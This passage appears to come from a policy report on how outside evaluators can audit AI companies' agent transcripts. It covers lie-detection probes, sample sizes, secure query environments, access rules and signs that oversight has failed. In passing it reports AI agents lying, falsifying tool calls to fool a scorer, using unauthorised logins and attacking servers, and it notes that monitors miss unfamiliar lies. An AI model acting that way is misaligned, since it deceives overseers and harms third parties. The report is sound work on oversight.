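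In the first task, the probe used 4 to 100 of a model's answers to estimate the gap in how the model treated two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

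The second task involved a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they used, because a yes-or-no answer contains no sign of which input produced it. Full access to the internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

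The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. But on one of the four models, extra transcripts could make up for the lack of internal access.

These scores fell sharply when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Probes with all the data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. Adding training transcripts often made the results on other kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details peculiar to the original lies. A company that tunes its monitor on a past incident could have the same problem if a later one involves a different kind of lie.

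The experiments did not vary access to logs. The transcripts in the third task were short questions and answers, and the researchers had already labelled each reply as honest or a lie. Real auditors don't get such labels, and their transcripts contain tool calls, false starts and sometimes tampering. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could also use logs. A useful experiment would give auditors the same agent runs in several forms, such as raw, summarised and redacted, and count the planted misdeeds they find in each. Until someone does this, a company can't cite the study as evidence that extra computing power makes up for withheld traces.

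### How many transcripts a reader needs

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 shows misbehaviour. A randomly chosen transcript then has a 1 − 1/10,000 chance of being clean, so the chance that all *n* transcripts in a sample are clean is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. The chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

A bad transcript is useful only if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers miss half the bad transcripts, the calculation has to use a rate of one in 20,000.

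| Transcripts in the sample | Chance of including a case | Chance of recognising one, if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 transcripts would take one person about two and a half years to read. A model has to read them first, and the evaluator can estimate how much it misses by mixing in known cases. If the model catches 50 of the 100 planted cases, its true success rate on cases like those is probably between 40% and 60%. The planted cases should vary, since a detector can do well on familiar lies and badly on new ones.

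Many cases of misbehaviour could remain even if a review finds none. If perfect reviewers found no cases in 30,000 transcripts, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000. A company with 10 million transcripts a month could still have nearly 1,000 cases a month.

An evaluator can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely. If all the misbehaviour is among the 5% of runs in which an agent has internet access, the rate in that group is one in 500, and a sample of 1,500 transcripts from it has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The evaluator should still draw a smaller sample from the other 95% of runs, in case its guess about where to look is wrong.

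The company also shouldn't save effort by handing over every transcript from ten random days. If the agents misbehaved during only one week of the year, ten random days would miss that week about 82% of the time.

This arithmetic doesn't work for excerpts that the company chooses, because it depends on every transcript having the same chance of selection. Suppose the company holds 10 million transcripts, 1,000 of them bad, and picks 300 to show an evaluator. The chance of including a bad one is close to zero if the company picks the most reassuring transcripts, and close to 100% if it searches for misbehaviour and shares what it finds. The evaluator doesn't know which the company did, so they can't infer anything about the other 9,999,700 transcripts from 300 clean excerpts. Excerpts can still prove that something happened, so one authentic transcript of an agent attacking a stranger's server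 is enough to refute a claim that this never occurs.

The evaluator therefore has to choose the sample. The company should first send the evaluator a numbered list with the hash of every transcript. The evaluator then picks numbers at random, and the company produces those transcripts. The company can't substitute a cleaner version, because the hash wouldn't match. If it refuses to produce a transcript without a good reason, the evaluator should treat that as evidence against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for unjustified refusals generally.

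The company could still leave a whole system off the list. Brundage and colleagues suggest detecting this by comparing the company's activities with records of how much computing power it used. They admit this is hard to do well, so an evaluator should also ask staff which systems they use and check that each one is on the list.

### Searching records without copying them

Evaluators can answer some questions without reading or copying records. In a secure query environment, the evaluator writes a search that runs on the real records and receives only the answer. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors get full access to mock versions of the model and data, develop their tests on them, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. For logs, the mock data could be a few thousand invented transcripts in the company's format. The environment needs well-organised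 records, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping audit trails in structured formats that auditors can query under defined permissions.

With this kind of access, an evaluator could ask how many runs included a login the user had not authorised. A model inside the environment would check every transcript and return a count, such as 212. No passwords or medical details would leave the environment. Because the evaluator could search the entire collection, this would be much better than a sample for finding rare cases of a known kind.

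Several harmless-looking answers can together expose a person. Suppose the environment refuses to report on fewer than 20 accounts. A researcher asks how many accounts in one county mentioned surgery and gets 31. The researcher then asks the same question, excluding accounts at roofing companies, and gets 30. Both answers are above the minimum, but together they reveal that someone at a roofing company mentioned surgery.

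The environment can prevent this by adding a small random error to each answer, but an error of three or four would also hide three real attacks. It makes sense to add this error to counts of customer chats and give exact counts for the company's own test transcripts.

A query also finds only what the evaluator thought to look for. Nobody would have searched for agents falsifying tool calls to fool a scorer before learning that agents did this. And if the model doing the counting makes mistakes, the evaluator can't tell from the number 212. The evaluator should be able to read random samples of both the flagged and unflagged runs.

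The company usually owns the machines, so it might alter an answer or watch the evaluator's searches. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, could reduce both risks. It encrypts the data so that the machine's owner can't read it, and it can prove which program it ran. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested this with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though by January 2026 only on small systems that weren't in production. Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts this way would be a much larger job.

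### Six forms of access compared

The ratings in this table are judgements and assume the company takes ordinary precautions. "Misuse" means the risk that a reader or thief uses attack instructions from the records.

| Form of access | Detection | Misuse | Privacy risk | Risk to trade secrets | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Weak: shows trends, not causes | Very low | Low, unless groups are small | Low | Poor: the company does the counting | Low |
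| Company-chosen excerpts | Weak: can prove that something happened, but not how often | Low after redaction | Low after redaction | Low | Poor: the company does the choosing | Low |
| Copies of a random sample | Good for common problems; rare ones need huge samples | High if the records include attacks | High for customer chats | High for raw traces | Good, if the evaluator draws the sample | Moderate |
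| Queries in a secure environment | Good for known patterns, poor for surprises | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Fair: better with an enclave | High at first, then low |
| On-site reading of raw records | Good, including for surprises | Moderate: readers can remember | Moderate | Moderate | Fair: the company runs the computers | High |
| Embedded staff | Best: they can also learn which records exist | Moderate | Moderate | High | Mixed: they see the most but need the company's goodwill | Very high |

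Embedded staff are best at detection, but a company can combine forms of access so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. An evaluator could use queries to search the full collection for known problems, then read a random sample on site to look for unknown ones. If it finds a new kind of misbehaviour in the sample, it can write a query to count the cases in the full collection. This detects most of what an embedded team would without keeping evaluators on site all year, although they would learn less from conversations with staff.

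Giving evaluators copies of raw samples has few advantages over letting them read the samples on site. Copies let an evaluator work without the company watching, which matters when the evaluator suspects that the company is altering records. Otherwise, an evaluator can detect about as much on site, with less risk of a leak. The best records to copy are those that pose little hazard, such as logs of tests in which an agent lies about an invented spreadsheet.

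Statistics are useful mainly as a check on other forms of access. If a company reports 12 serious incidents in a quarter and an outside team estimates several hundred from a random sample, either the company's monitor or its definition of "serious" needs attention.

### A sample rule set

The table below lists access rules for a hypothetical AI company that sells agents to businesses and uses unreleased models internally. It leaves out courts and police because a court order or warrant would set its own terms.

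| Reader | Records | Conditions | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reviewers | The flagged passage, then more of the run if needed | Account data hidden; a written reason for each extra step | When the reviewer closes the case |
| Embedded evaluators | All records of training, tests and internal use, with raw traces; a random sample of de-identified customer runs | Reading on company machines; the evaluators draw the sample; only notes, counts and short quotations leave | Two weeks after the evaluators check their final draft |
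| Outside researchers | Answers from the secure query environment | Vetting; blurred counts for customer chats | After six months, unless renewed |
| Safety regulator | The same test and internal records | Immediate copies if it suspects tampering; a judge's approval to identify a customer | When the case closes, and the regulator deletes its copies |
| A customer whose agent caused an incident | The full record of that run, including the raw trace | Reading on the company's website, with passwords and attack steps removed | 90 days after the company notifies the customer |
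| The public | Quarterly totals; redacted incident reports | A specialist checks for usable attack details | No end date |

The large American companies don't currently let customers read raw traces. Doing so would be justified after an incident because the roofing company, for example, can't tell from a summary whether the agent had noticed that it lacked permission.

**Emergency access.** If someone's life is in danger or an attack is under way, the duty officer can open any record immediately and send victims the details they need to protect themselves. The system alerts a second person outside the officer's team at the same time. The access lasts 72 hours, and the second person writes a review within five working days.

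Declaring an emergency also stops automatic deletion of the records concerned. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company deleted key data on schedule before anyone investigated, and they recommend keeping data from flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

**Appeal against redaction.** The company has to say whether each passage it removes contains attack instructions, personal data or a trade secret. The evaluator can appeal to a neutral reviewer whom both sides chose in advance. The reviewer reads the passage and decides within ten working days. Until then, the evaluator can publish the rest of the report and state whether the missing passage supports or weakens the report's conclusions. If the company won't show the passage to the reviewer, it loses the appeal, but the reviewer can still exclude attack instructions that work from the public version.

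Casper and colleagues suggested a similar process for the opposite situation, where a company objects to an auditor's request. The same reviewer could handle both.

**Expiry of restrictions.** If nobody renews a restriction by the review date on the record's label, the neutral reviewer decides whether the record becomes public. Release isn't automatic, because a clerical oversight could then release a working attack.

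### How the rules could fail

Each rule could stay officially in force but stop working in practice. The company and its evaluators should agree in advance on what would be signs of this.

| Rule | How it could fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for company reviewers | Staff paste in the same reason every time | Identical wording in hundreds of lookups |
| Random samples for evaluators | The company leaves a system off the list | Staff mention a tool that never appears in any sampled run |
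| Secure queries for researchers | Someone combines answers to identify a person | A series of queries that differ by one condition |
| Records for the regulator | Officials pass chats to another agency | An unrelated case file quotes a chat that the regulator held |
| Traces for affected customers | The company avoids calling anything an incident | Customers complain about runs for which they received no notice |
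| Public totals | The company narrows its definition of an incident | Reported incidents fall, but the rate in the random sample doesn't |
| Emergency access | Staff use it to avoid the normal procedure | Emergency openings rise, but confirmed emergencies don't |
| Appeals | Evaluators stop appealing to protect the relationship | Heavily redacted reports and no appeals for a year |
| Expiry | Someone renews every restriction without checking | The record of a flaw is still restricted long after users have installed the patch |

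Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Emergency openings might rise because staff have become more careful, and a year without appeals might mean that the redactions were reasonable. To test the second explanation, the neutral reviewer could read 20 randomly chosen redacted passages. If 15 of them contain only embarrassing facts, the evaluators should have appealed.

The company shouldn't be the only one checking for these signs, since several would reveal its own misconduct. The evaluators are well placed to check the sampling, the public totals and the treatment of customers. Someone else has to check the appeals, because evaluators who have stopped challenging the company are unlikely to say so. The neutral reviewer could do this and publish the number of passages removed, appealed and restored each year.
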